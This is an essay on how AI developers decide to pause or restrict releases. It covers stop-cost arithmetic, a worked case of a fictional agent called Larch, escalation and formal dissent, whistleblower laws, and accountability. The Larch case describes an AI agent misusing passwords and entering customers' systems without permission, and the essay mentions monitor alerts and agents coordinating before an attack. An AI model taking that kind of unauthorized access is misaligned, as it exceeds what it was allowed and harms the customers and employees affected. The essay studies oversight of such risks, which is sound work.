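A waiting period without conditions is weaker. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The article mentions no conditions that must be met before the research begins. Staff have time to find a problem and object, but if they don't object, the research goes ahead. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told reporters in August that pacing should mean giving a developer enough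 time to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed delay.

### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule can show how likely a danger has to be before stopping makes sense.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that the finding leads to a serious loss if the company proceeds | Unknown |
| L | The size of that loss | $2 billion |
| r | The share of the loss that stopping would avoid | 0.5 |
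| C | The cost of stopping | $30 million |

If the company proceeds, the expected loss is p·L. If it stops, it pays C and still faces the part of the loss that stopping cannot prevent, p·(1−r)·L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

C + p·(1−r)·L < p·L

which simplifies to

p·r·L > C

With the values in the table, r·L is $1 billion, so the company should stop if p, the chance of disaster, is above 3%. Someone who wants to proceed needs to be confident only that p is below 3%, not that the model is safe.

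Now suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, because most of it would fall on strangers who never sue. The company's L is then $100 million, and the threshold for stopping rises from 3% to 30%. At any probability between the two, an executive who counts only the company's money will correctly calculate that he should proceed. If p is 10%, stopping costs $30 million and avoids $100 million of expected loss, but only $10 million of that loss would have been the company's. The developer therefore has to decide in advance whose losses count, and set L accordingly.

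The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $2 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $20 million. That is too lenient if the larger loss would include many deaths or destroy the company. People will also disagree about the probability p, perhaps by a factor of ten. But they can at least find out whether they disagree about the danger, the cost of a delay, or how much a delay would achieve.

### A default for Larch

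Suppose waiting a month for a repair to Larch would cost $30 million, and a serious break-in across many customers would cause $2 billion in damage. Estimating p means asking how many of Larch's unauthorized entries would reach something valuable, and how soon anybody would notice. Larch's 2% failure rate in testing is not p, because with thousands of tasks a day Larch would almost certainly enter some systems without permission, but most of those entries might do no harm.

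Pruitt has also offered Haldane a partial stop, releasing Larch without the ability to act in other systems. Suppose disappointing customers in this way would cost $6 million. The partial stop would avoid 45% of the loss instead of 50%, since some customers would connect Larch to other systems themselves.

| Comparison | Threshold if all losses count | Threshold if the company bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|
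| Restricted release is better than full release | p above 0.7% | p above 6.7% |
| Waiting is better than restricted release | p above 24% | Never |

The second row compares only the extra cost of waiting, $24 million, with the extra loss that waiting avoids, which is 5% of L. If the evaluator thinks p is 8%, the head of security thinks 3% and the product lead thinks 1%, they don't need to resolve their disagreement, because each of them should prefer the restricted release once all the losses are counted.

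That also makes it a good default. Pruitt adds another line to the record: "If Peter Haldane has not decided by Thursday at noon, Larch goes out on Wednesday with the ability to act in other systems turned off." She asks Haldane to agree to the line on Monday, because a default is a decision made early and she has no right to make it for him. The engineer in charge of the release then immediately turns the feature off and sets the software to require approval from both Haldane and the head of safety before it can be turned back on, so nobody has to remember to apply the default on Thursday.

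Every default gives the person who favors it a reason to be slow. If the default were to release Larch unchanged, the product lead could get that outcome by taking a week to estimate the cost of a delay. Under Pruitt's default, the head of safety could keep the feature off by never replying. To prevent this, the developer can require her to answer yes or no, with reasons, by Wednesday evening. If she misses the deadline, the feature stays off, but she has to explain to the chief executive why she missed it.

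### False alarms and tired responders

A developer can let weak evidence trigger a short stop, and use the time to find out whether a longer one is necessary. Researchers will object that this means constant pauses for false alarms, but a short pause can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. If pausing for half an hour costs $50,000 and would avoid $10 million of damage when an alert is real, the pause breaks even if one alert in 200 is real. A month's halt should require much stronger evidence.

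This arithmetic leaves out how false alarms affect the people who answer them. The clearest evidence comes from hospitals. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the monitors on 77 intensive-care beds. They checked 12,671 of the irregular-heartbeat alarms and found that 89% were false. Staff who hear that many alarms respond more slowly or turn the volume down. This lowers r in the rule, because a stop avoids nothing if the person who should order it has stopped paying attention.

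An urgent alert at OpenAI can occupy three teams for up to half an hour. One alert a week would be tolerable, but ten a day would take up to five hours, and tired responders would start finding reasons to call alerts false. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts led to a stop, so outsiders cannot tell how heavy the load on its staff is.

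Because attention is limited, the company can cap how many alerts reach the highest level and have someone repair the monitor after each false one. It should also require a written reason for clearing an alert, so that dismissing one carelessly takes slightly more effort than pausing briefly. Raising the threshold until alerts become rare is dangerous, because it could easily have filtered out the June alert that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

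### Rivals that do not stop

OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose out to faster ones. Its worry is understandable, because in August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest training run, Anthropic argued that it had no need to slow down as long as its safeguards held. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

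This cost belongs in C, where people can examine it and may find it smaller than they feared. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI lost time on its best model, which may have been expensive, but very few of its chips sat idle. These are the company's own figures for a single week.

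Competition can also reduce r. If a rival is about to release a model that is equally good at helping criminals write malicious software, holding back one's own prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker for a fault like Larch's, because the risk that Larch will break into a customer's payroll system doesn't depend on what rivals release. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident forced it to, suggests that a developer can sometimes wait while its competitors keep working. An executive who cites rivals as a reason not to stop should have to write down whether they raise C or lower r, and by roughly how much.

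## Taking a refused finding higher

On Thursday morning, an hour before the deadline, Peter Haldane decides to release Larch with the ability to act in other systems turned off. But he refuses to block customers from connecting Larch to their own systems during the month before the repair is ready. Pruitt had added that to her request on Wednesday, after an engineer pointed out that customers could make the connection with a short program, which would bring the danger back.

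Haldane's refusal is reasonable. The developer estimates that customers' own connections account for 5% of the possible $2 billion loss, or $100 million, and that blocking them would cost $4 million. The block is worth its cost only if the chance of a serious break-in is above 4%. The evaluator thinks the chance is 8% and the head of security thinks it is 3%, and Haldane trusts the head of security. The head of safety cannot stop him, because her veto covers only the ability that the developer builds into Larch.

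### The steps after a refusal

| Step | What the owner does | When she goes on to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the request | Puts the decision she wants in one sentence and checks that the decider understood it | He refuses it again |
| Get written reasons | Asks for them by a set hour | They do not arrive, or she can show that they are wrong or incomplete |
| Register a formal dissent | States a disagreement that obliges somebody higher to rule on it | The next person up is too close to the decider, or also refuses |
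| Go to a separate authority or the board | Presents the dissent to someone who does not answer for the launch | Nobody considers it, or they refuse and the danger is grave |
| Use a protected outside channel | Reports to a public body that the law names | |

These steps take days. If the activity could do serious harm within hours, whoever holds stop authority should use it first and argue afterwards.

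Restating the request can help, because people often refuse something other than what the owner meant. Linda Ham stopped the search for pictures of Columbia's wing without learning which engineers needed them. In *Selling Issues to Top Management*, Dutton and Ashford (1993) argue that executives have time for only a few of the issues competing for their attention, so a middle manager has to sell them an issue. She chooses how to describe it, whether to tie it to a goal they already have, whom to bring along, and whether to raise it privately or through a formal channel. Dutton and Ashford built this theory from earlier research and collected no data. In 2001 they and two colleagues published an analysis of 82 accounts of such attempts at a hospital. The managers said that timing, persistence and allies were important, but they were recalling their own efforts, so some may have mistaken luck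 for skill.

Pruitt should put the harm to the customer's employees first and the loss of the contract second, even if the contract is the easier sell. If she tells Haldane that a break-in would lose the company its largest contract, and the customer then says it doesn't mind the risk, her argument fails, but the customer's employees are in as much danger as before.

Because Haldane gives his reasons in writing, she can check them. He replies on Thursday evening that he accepts the 3% estimate and that customers are responsible for what they build. The estimate might be wrong, but she can't prove it. His second reason is weaker, because the developer had already agreed to count losses to outsiders.

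### NASA's formal dissent process

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended in 2003 that NASA create an independent authority over technical requirements. At NASA today, programme managers control budgets and schedules, but separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health must agree before a manager accepts a serious safety risk. These authorities do not get their funding from the programmes they check. Anyone whose life is at risk, such as an astronaut on a spaceflight, must also consent, either directly or through a representative. An AI developer could hardly ask for consent from everyone whose records are on a hospital's network, so someone has to decide on their behalf.

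A NASA engineer who loses an argument can agree, disagree but support the decision, or register a formal dissent. The dissenter and the manager then write up the dispute together, setting out the facts they agree on and each one's position and recommendation. They present it jointly to the next level of both lines of authority. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal to further levels, up to the NASA administrator. Managers are supposed to settle the dispute before acting if they can. They may proceed before it is settled, but they have to tell the next level.

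Writing the account together is probably the most useful part for an AI developer to copy, because the manager cannot later claim to have misunderstood the objection, and the engineer has to find out exactly where they disagree.

NASA had a public test of this arrangement in June 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam on a part of the fuel tank that NASA had not yet redesigned. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He said the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a long delay would crowd the flights left before the shuttle retired. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew had a refuge. Discovery returned safely, though that does not prove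 Griffin was right. But he knew the objection and answered it, whereas the managers of Columbia's last flight never properly considered the engineers' request.

NASA's experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule is less encouraging. In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts to the station, but several thrusters failed on the way and the capsule leaked helium. NASA and Boeing argued for weeks about whether the crew should come home in it. NASA sent the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA published its investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, the administrator, said the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership rather than hardware. Staff told investigators about shouting in meetings and managers who dismissed views that did not fit the outcome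 they wanted.

The cautious side won the argument over Starliner, so dissent at NASA could influence decisions. But disagreeing was still hard after two decades of formal procedure, and some engineers may have kept quiet to avoid being shouted at.

### Why people stop after the first refusal

In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argue that silence often comes from how a company works rather than from timid individuals. Managers who fear criticism, or who think dissent is unhealthy, give staff few ways to report bad news upwards. Staff then come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The paper presents a theory without data. In 2003, the two researchers and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 34 of whom could recall at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. One such concern in a whole career would have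 been enough for an employee to be counted among the 34.

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) reports a survey of 51 teams at a company that made office furniture. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake, without humiliation or punishment. Teams with more of it asked for help and discussed errors more, and teams that did so were rated higher by people who received or observed their work. The survey cannot show which came first, since success may also make a team more relaxed. It also covers only how safe people feel with their own teammates, and an evaluator who is comfortable telling her colleagues that a test failed may still be afraid to tell the chief operating officer that he is wrong.

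Detert and Edmondson (2011) come closer to Pruitt's situation in *Implicit Voice Theories*. They interviewed 190 employees of a large technology company, then tested their findings with surveys of other working adults. Many people held unspoken rules about speaking to superiors. They believed, for example, that they needed solid data or a solution first, that they should never go over the boss's head, and that speaking up would damage their careers. People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after the researchers controlled for personality and the boss's behavior.

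A friendly executive who invites staff to bring him their concerns will therefore not persuade everyone to do so. An appeal means going over someone's head, often with incomplete data, which breaks two of those rules. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring were willing to speak, but others in their position may not have been. A developer can help by making the appeal part of the owner's job. If Pruitt's duties require her to appeal when she thinks a refusal rests on a mistake, she does not need to be unusually brave, and Haldane is less likely to take the appeal as a personal attack.

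### Free to speak, but not owed an answer

Staff at some AI developers are unusually free to criticise their employers. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned over safety, and added that the company had no plan yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that Tomek Korbak of OpenAI posted on 11 September 2026 that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him less than three weeks later, though it says this was not for speaking out.

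Even where this freedom is secure, nobody has to reply. An employee entitled to an answer knows who must give it and by when, and that it must include reasons. The table compares several channels by that standard.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | What the company or agency must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Any employee | Suspected violations of the framework | Track and investigate the report |
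| Anthropic's 2025 policy, since rewritten | Any employee, anonymously | Suspected breaches of the policy | Investigate; send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a director |
| Internal process required by SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage the gravest risks | Catastrophic danger, or violations of the law | Send monthly updates to the employee; inform officers and directors every quarter |
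| Internal channel under the EU's whistleblower directive | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of certain EU laws | Acknowledge within seven days; report back within three months after that |
| NASA's formal dissent | Staff who dispute a decision | Any decision important enough to warrant higher review | Give a ruling at a higher level |

Only NASA's process clearly covers a manager who has followed every rule but may still be wrong. Haldane had the right to refuse the block, so a report accusing him of violating a policy would fail. The monthly updates under SB 53 are the closest California comes to giving employees an entitlement, but employees may learn from them only that the investigation is continuing.

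OpenAI also runs an anonymous reporting line. Such lines are useful because an evaluator may want to report her own manager, but they suit misconduct better than technical disagreement. If only three people ran a test, an anonymous report about it will not stay anonymous for long, and the person deciding cannot easily ask its author what she meant.

Heavy use of internal reporting channels may be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies and found that companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, so the reports themselves may explain little of the difference. Even so, a rise in reports does not necessarily mean that a company is getting worse.

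Access to the board does not guarantee an answer either. Reuters reports that the warnings about ordinary security reached OpenAI's directors, but that the employees believed management did not act on them. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working.

### What the whistleblower laws cover

SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act. The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

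Its protections are narrower than they first appear. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Pruitt would probably qualify, but the engineer who noticed the customers' connections might not, even though he knows more about them. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Pruitt would have to argue that a $2 billion break-in across many customers was one incident, and that a 3% or 8% chance of it was a substantial danger. These provisions also do not protect reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. Other California law protects employees more generally if they report a suspected legal violation, but releasing a risky model may be legal.

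The EU's directive covers more people, and it protects those who go to the press if their earlier reports led to no appropriate action, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. The directive was due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026, and the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. But employees still need reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the law, and it is unclear how much the directive would help someone who works in San Francisco for an American company.

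### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had already used internal routes. Mikita Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning humans could no longer follow. He told the Wall Street Journal that he shared a proposal with colleagues and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, carried by Hindustan Times). He also discussed a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, and says OpenAI had authorised him to do so. Korbak had argued internally for METR to get more access for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

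In September a news site published details of how OpenAI's Astra model worked, and the company began looking for the source. Its security staff asked to see Balesni's and Korbak's messages with Greenblatt on the private messaging app Signal, and found that some had been set to disappear. OpenAI says the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that using Signal was not the only reason it dismissed them. The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking confidential information. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, says she opened an executive's email by mistake, through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it immediately.

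Outsiders cannot settle who is right. A company has good reason to protect the design of its models, and someone who cares about safety can still mishandle a secret. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. This account comes from Balesni himself, and Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is arguing against self-regulation.

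The dismissals can discourage others even if OpenAI was justified, because colleagues do not know which conversation was not allowed. A developer that works with outside assessors should write down what staff may tell them, which tools to use and who can approve an exception. Korbak wants rules of this kind. If OpenAI gave each dismissed person and the board's safety committee a written reason for the dismissal, the directors could also more easily check that an owner had not lost her job for an unwelcome finding.

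### The resignations and public warnings of 2026

Several people left AI developers in 2026 and criticised them publicly. They left for different reasons, though their departures are often taken as proof that the internal channels do not work.

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, and urged other researchers to call for different conditions. His posts reached 100 million people, Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. Anthropic did not immediately comment, but Coxon considered its safety efforts sincere, according to the Greek outlet Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He thought that no company could safely build AI more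 capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's leaders could not have met either condition on their own, so his resignation is little evidence of how the company treats a particular finding.

David Robinson's case bears more directly on OpenAI's procedures. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he says the company is not taking enough care as it rushes between launches. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. He knew the formal routes better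 than almost anyone, but does not seem to have thought they could produce the change he wanted. Again, though, he was objecting to the company's culture rather than appealing against a specific refusal.

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, gave even less detail when he left in February. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but he did not say which actions he meant.

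The broadest account is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published in November and which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Many employees no longer believe that the most powerful unreleased models can be made safe to release, and some think that training should stop. Researchers fear that executives will choose profit over safety, and several employees called executives out of touch. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

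Two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and employees who trust their managers have less reason to call a reporter. Mills also does not report how many of the two dozen had tried an internal channel or what reply they got. Still, they had a great deal to lose and chose to speak to a journalist, which SB 53 would not protect. This suggests that some of them expect little from the channels they have, but it does not show that the channels have failed in most cases.

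### Leaving or staying

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes a dilemma for anyone in an organisation that is getting worse. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. But a complaint is more effective if the person making it could plausibly leave.

AI researchers can make that threat more easily than most employees. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees told her they had helped push OpenAI towards supporting regulation. OpenAI replied that it has a lot of internal debate but bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that objecting inside or quitting publicly works well for the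 effort involved, partly because companies fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys. He does not measure this, and a programme manager like Pruitt is easier to replace than a famous scientist.

Resigning can attract attention that an internal memo would not. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to pace their progress. But Amodei had warned about the dangers before, and the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the industry, so Coxon may have influenced when Amodei spoke more than what he said. People who leave also lose access to the models, so they can no longer supply new evidence, and they may not be free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested shares. It dropped the practice after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and the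 journalist Kelsey Piper exposed it.

When the dispute is over a single finding, staying is usually better than resigning while an appeal is open. If Pruitt resigned on Friday, Larch would be released on Wednesday without the block, and her deputy would have to start the argument again. Resigning makes more sense when the company's leaders have considered and rejected an objection to its general direction, because nobody inside is left to persuade. An employee can also refuse to work on one project and keep her job, if the company allows it.

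### Pruitt's appeal

A rule modelled on NASA's lets an owner at the developer appeal the chief operating officer's decisions to the chair of the board's safety committee, Frances Doyle, who must rule within two working days. The appeal bypasses the chief executive, who is Haldane's friend and shares his responsibility for revenue.

On Friday Pruitt and Haldane write one page together. They agree that the connections put $100 million at risk and that the block would cost $4 million. They disagree about whether the chance of a serious break-in is closer to 3% or 8%, and about whether the company should worry about programs that customers write. Doyle speaks to both of them on Monday morning, with the head of security and the product lead on the call.

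Doyle asks which connections would do the damage. The head of security thinks connections to payroll systems account for $80 million of the $100 million. The product lead says blocking only those would cost $1 million, because few customers have asked for them.

| Option | Cost | Loss at risk that it would avoid | Worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block payroll connections | $1 million | $80 million | 1.25% |
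| Block the remaining connections as well | A further $3 million | A further $20 million | 15% |

Doyle does not have to decide whose estimate is right, because at either 3% or 8% the company should block the payroll connections and leave the others alone. She orders this on Monday afternoon and writes that the company must count harm to its customers' employees, regardless of who wrote the program.

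Pruitt did not get everything she asked for, and Haldane was right about most of the connections. The engineer adds the block on Tuesday morning, and the evaluator spends the afternoon trying to get around it. Pruitt attaches the joint page, Doyle's ruling and Haldane's original reasons to the record.

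## Making the decision-maker answer

The developer releases Larch on Wednesday with payroll connections blocked and the rest open. Under its rules, an executive who overrides a safety recommendation must explain the decision to the board's safety committee at its next meeting, in this case three weeks later. Peter Haldane knew this when he first read the finding on Monday. Whether it improved his decision depends partly on whether he could guess what the committee wanted to hear.

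### When having to explain improves a decision

Psychologists study accountability by asking people to make judgements and telling some of them they will have to justify their answers. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and concluded that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached a decision than about how it turned out.

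Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, he added, people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done. Few workplaces meet these conditions.

The details of accountability matter partly because they can change how people reason. In an experiment in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), participants gave their thoughts on controversial political questions. Those who expected to face someone whose politics they knew simply moved towards that person's views. Those who did not know the listener's politics considered more sides of the question and tried to anticipate objections. But when people had already committed to a position, having to defend it led them to pile up arguments for it.

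It helped that Haldane knew on Monday that he would have to answer for his decision. If the committee had first asked him after the launch, he would probably have looked for reasons he had been right. It is harder to keep him from knowing his questioners' views, because executives learn what directors like. The developer could ask committee members to keep their opinions to themselves until he has decided, and then choose two of his questioners by lot.

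Managers may also answer to the wrong people. *Do the Right Thing* reports that managers who have to justify a choice may favour the style of reasoning their own group accepts. In an advertising agency, for example, researchers tend to respect numbers, while creative staff prefer personal judgement. If Haldane answered only to other executives, he might talk mostly about customers, and an evaluator who answered only to evaluators might talk mostly about tests, yet both would sound careful to their colleagues. The committee should therefore include both executives and evaluators.

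Much of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which a bad judgement had no consequences for the participants. Thinking harder does not always help either, because people who expect to justify themselves sometimes give weight to irrelevant details.

### Judging the decision or its result

Suppose one executive approves only releases that each have a 3% chance of a serious break-in, while a reckless colleague approves releases that each have an 8% chance. After ten releases each, the careful executive has a 74% chance of a clean record and the reckless one has a 43% chance. A board that promoted people for having no accidents would often promote the reckless executive.

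Holding people accountable for results can also make them stick with a bad choice. In an experiment that Simonson and Staw published in 1992, students chose one of two beers to receive marketing money and then learned that it was selling badly. Those who expected to be asked how they made their decisions put less additional money into that beer than those who expected to answer for the results.

A ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants gave a different result. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for following good methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge.

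Forecasters learn repeatedly whether they were right, while an executive may override only a few serious findings in his career and never learn what would have happened otherwise. The committee should therefore judge each override by how he reached it, but it can check his probability estimates over many smaller decisions. If Haldane puts the chance of a break-in at 3% on forty records and six of those decisions lead to break-ins, he is either very unlucky or too optimistic.

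### Haldane's record

Haldane replied to Pruitt on Thursday evening with two reasons for refusing to block customers' connections. A full record of that override would have looked like this.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Larch on Wednesday with its ability to act in other systems turned off. Do not block customers' own connections. |
| Recommendation overridden | Joan Pruitt asked for a block on all such connections until the repair is ready. |
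| Evidence | Larch misused a password in 4 of 200 test runs. The connections put $100 million at risk, and the block would cost $4 million. |
| Best objection | The evaluator puts the chance of a serious break-in at 8%, for an expected loss of $8 million. |
| Answer to it | The head of security puts it at 3%, for an expected loss of $3 million. She has investigated similar break-ins and the evaluator has not. |
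| What would change the decision | Evidence that the chance is above 4%, or a cheaper way to block the worst connections. |
| Can anyone undo it? | An engineer can add the block in a morning. Nobody can undo a break-in. |
| Decider | Peter Haldane, Thursday at 18:40, six days before the release. |
| Later change | Frances Doyle, Monday: block payroll connections, because harm to customers' employees counts. |

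Haldane's other reason, that customers are responsible for what they build, isn't in the record because it doesn't answer the evaluator's objection. Writing the line about what would change his mind might have led him to ask which connections were dangerous. Doyle asked that question four days later, and it settled the dispute.

Haldane still has to answer for releasing Larch, but Doyle has to explain to the full board why she ruled against Pruitt's recommendation and left the other connections open. Another director should chair the meeting where the committee questions Haldane, because Doyle would otherwise be reviewing a decision she partly made.

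### The problem of many hands

Even in this small case, the release depended on an evaluator's test, the head of security's estimate, Haldane's decision and Doyle's ruling. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials.

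Thompson would hold each person responsible for what they did or failed to do, unless they were under compulsion or were ignorant through no fault of their own. Blaming one person does not reduce anyone else's share. He rejected two common solutions: blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing and had no way to find out, and blaming the whole organisation, which gives nobody in it much reason to act differently next time.

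For the July attack on Hugging Face, this means asking different people different questions. The team that saw the agents' message board in May should say whom it told. The staff who advised in June that the evaluation could continue should say what they thought the alert meant. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July should say what evidence they had that the repair worked. That person may never have heard of the message board, which would be a stronger excuse than any the others could give.

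In a 2014 article, Thompson argued for paying more attention to the people who design organisations. At OpenAI, someone was presumably responsible for how information passed between researchers and security staff. That person may never have decided anything about a particular evaluation, but has more to explain than most of the people who did.

### Whether risk officers made banks safer

Banks have been appointing senior people to answer for risk since the 1990s, and researchers disagree about whether it helped. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) found that American banks with stronger risk managers came through the 2008 financial crisis in better condition. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that banks held more new and risky derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency) after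 they appointed chief risk officers. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) found that the officers made no clear difference.

| Study | Banks | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 listed companies, 1995–2010 | The risk officer's rank and pay, and the experience and activity of the board's risk committee | Where these were stronger, share prices fell less on the worst days, and banks had fewer bad loans in the crisis |
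| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | The 157 largest, 1995–2010 | Whether the bank had a chief risk officer | More of the riskiest derivatives, but no more of the traditional kinds |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 banks, 2005–2015 | Banks that a 2010 law forced to appoint a risk officer or committee, and banks it did not force | No effect from committees, and at most weak evidence that officers increased risk |

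The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli's index mostly measures the risk officer's standing. Every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, but over the whole period that officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time. Pernell and her colleagues, like Balasubramanyan's group, looked at whether a bank had a risk officer. Balasubramanyan's group concludes that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having one.

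The studies also measured different kinds of risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management. A single bank could therefore fit both findings if it traded more derivatives than its rivals but still lost less on its worst days.

Pernell and her colleagues give two reasons why a risk officer might make things worse. The first is the officer's aims. According to the University of Toronto's account of the research, risk managers lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and regained it by promising to maximise profit for a given level of risk. The new derivatives looked like a good way to do that. JP Morgan's holdings of credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. The second reason is that trading managers relaxed because risk now seemed to be somebody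 else's job.

Banks' risk officers had less room to increase risk where the chief executive owned a lot of shares or large institutions had invested, according to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a notice for a talk by Dobbin.

These findings don't establish cause and effect. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk manager more power. In support of that explanation, they found that the banks with the greatest risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did afterwards. Balasubramanyan and colleagues have the better test of cause, because a law determined which banks had to change. But the banks they studied had no risk officer until the law required one, and may have given the new officers very little power.

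Appointing a head of safety is therefore not enough for a developer. If she is responsible for shipping quickly within a risk limit, her position is uncomfortably like that of the banks' risk officers. The product lead should also have to explain the dangers of his own launch, because otherwise he may stop looking for them once she arrives.

### Britain's Senior Managers regime

Britain went further than the American law and made individual bankers answer to a regulator. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in March 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

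Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, which the bank sends to the regulators along with a map of how the responsibilities fit together. Regulators approve people for these posts. Rules prescribe some of the responsibilities, including one for the bank's whistleblowing procedures, so a bank cannot leave them out. If two people share a job, each normally answers for all of it.

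To penalise a manager under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator has to show that the bank broke a rule, that she was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before the rules took effect. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, has said it will not judge managers with the benefit of hindsight.

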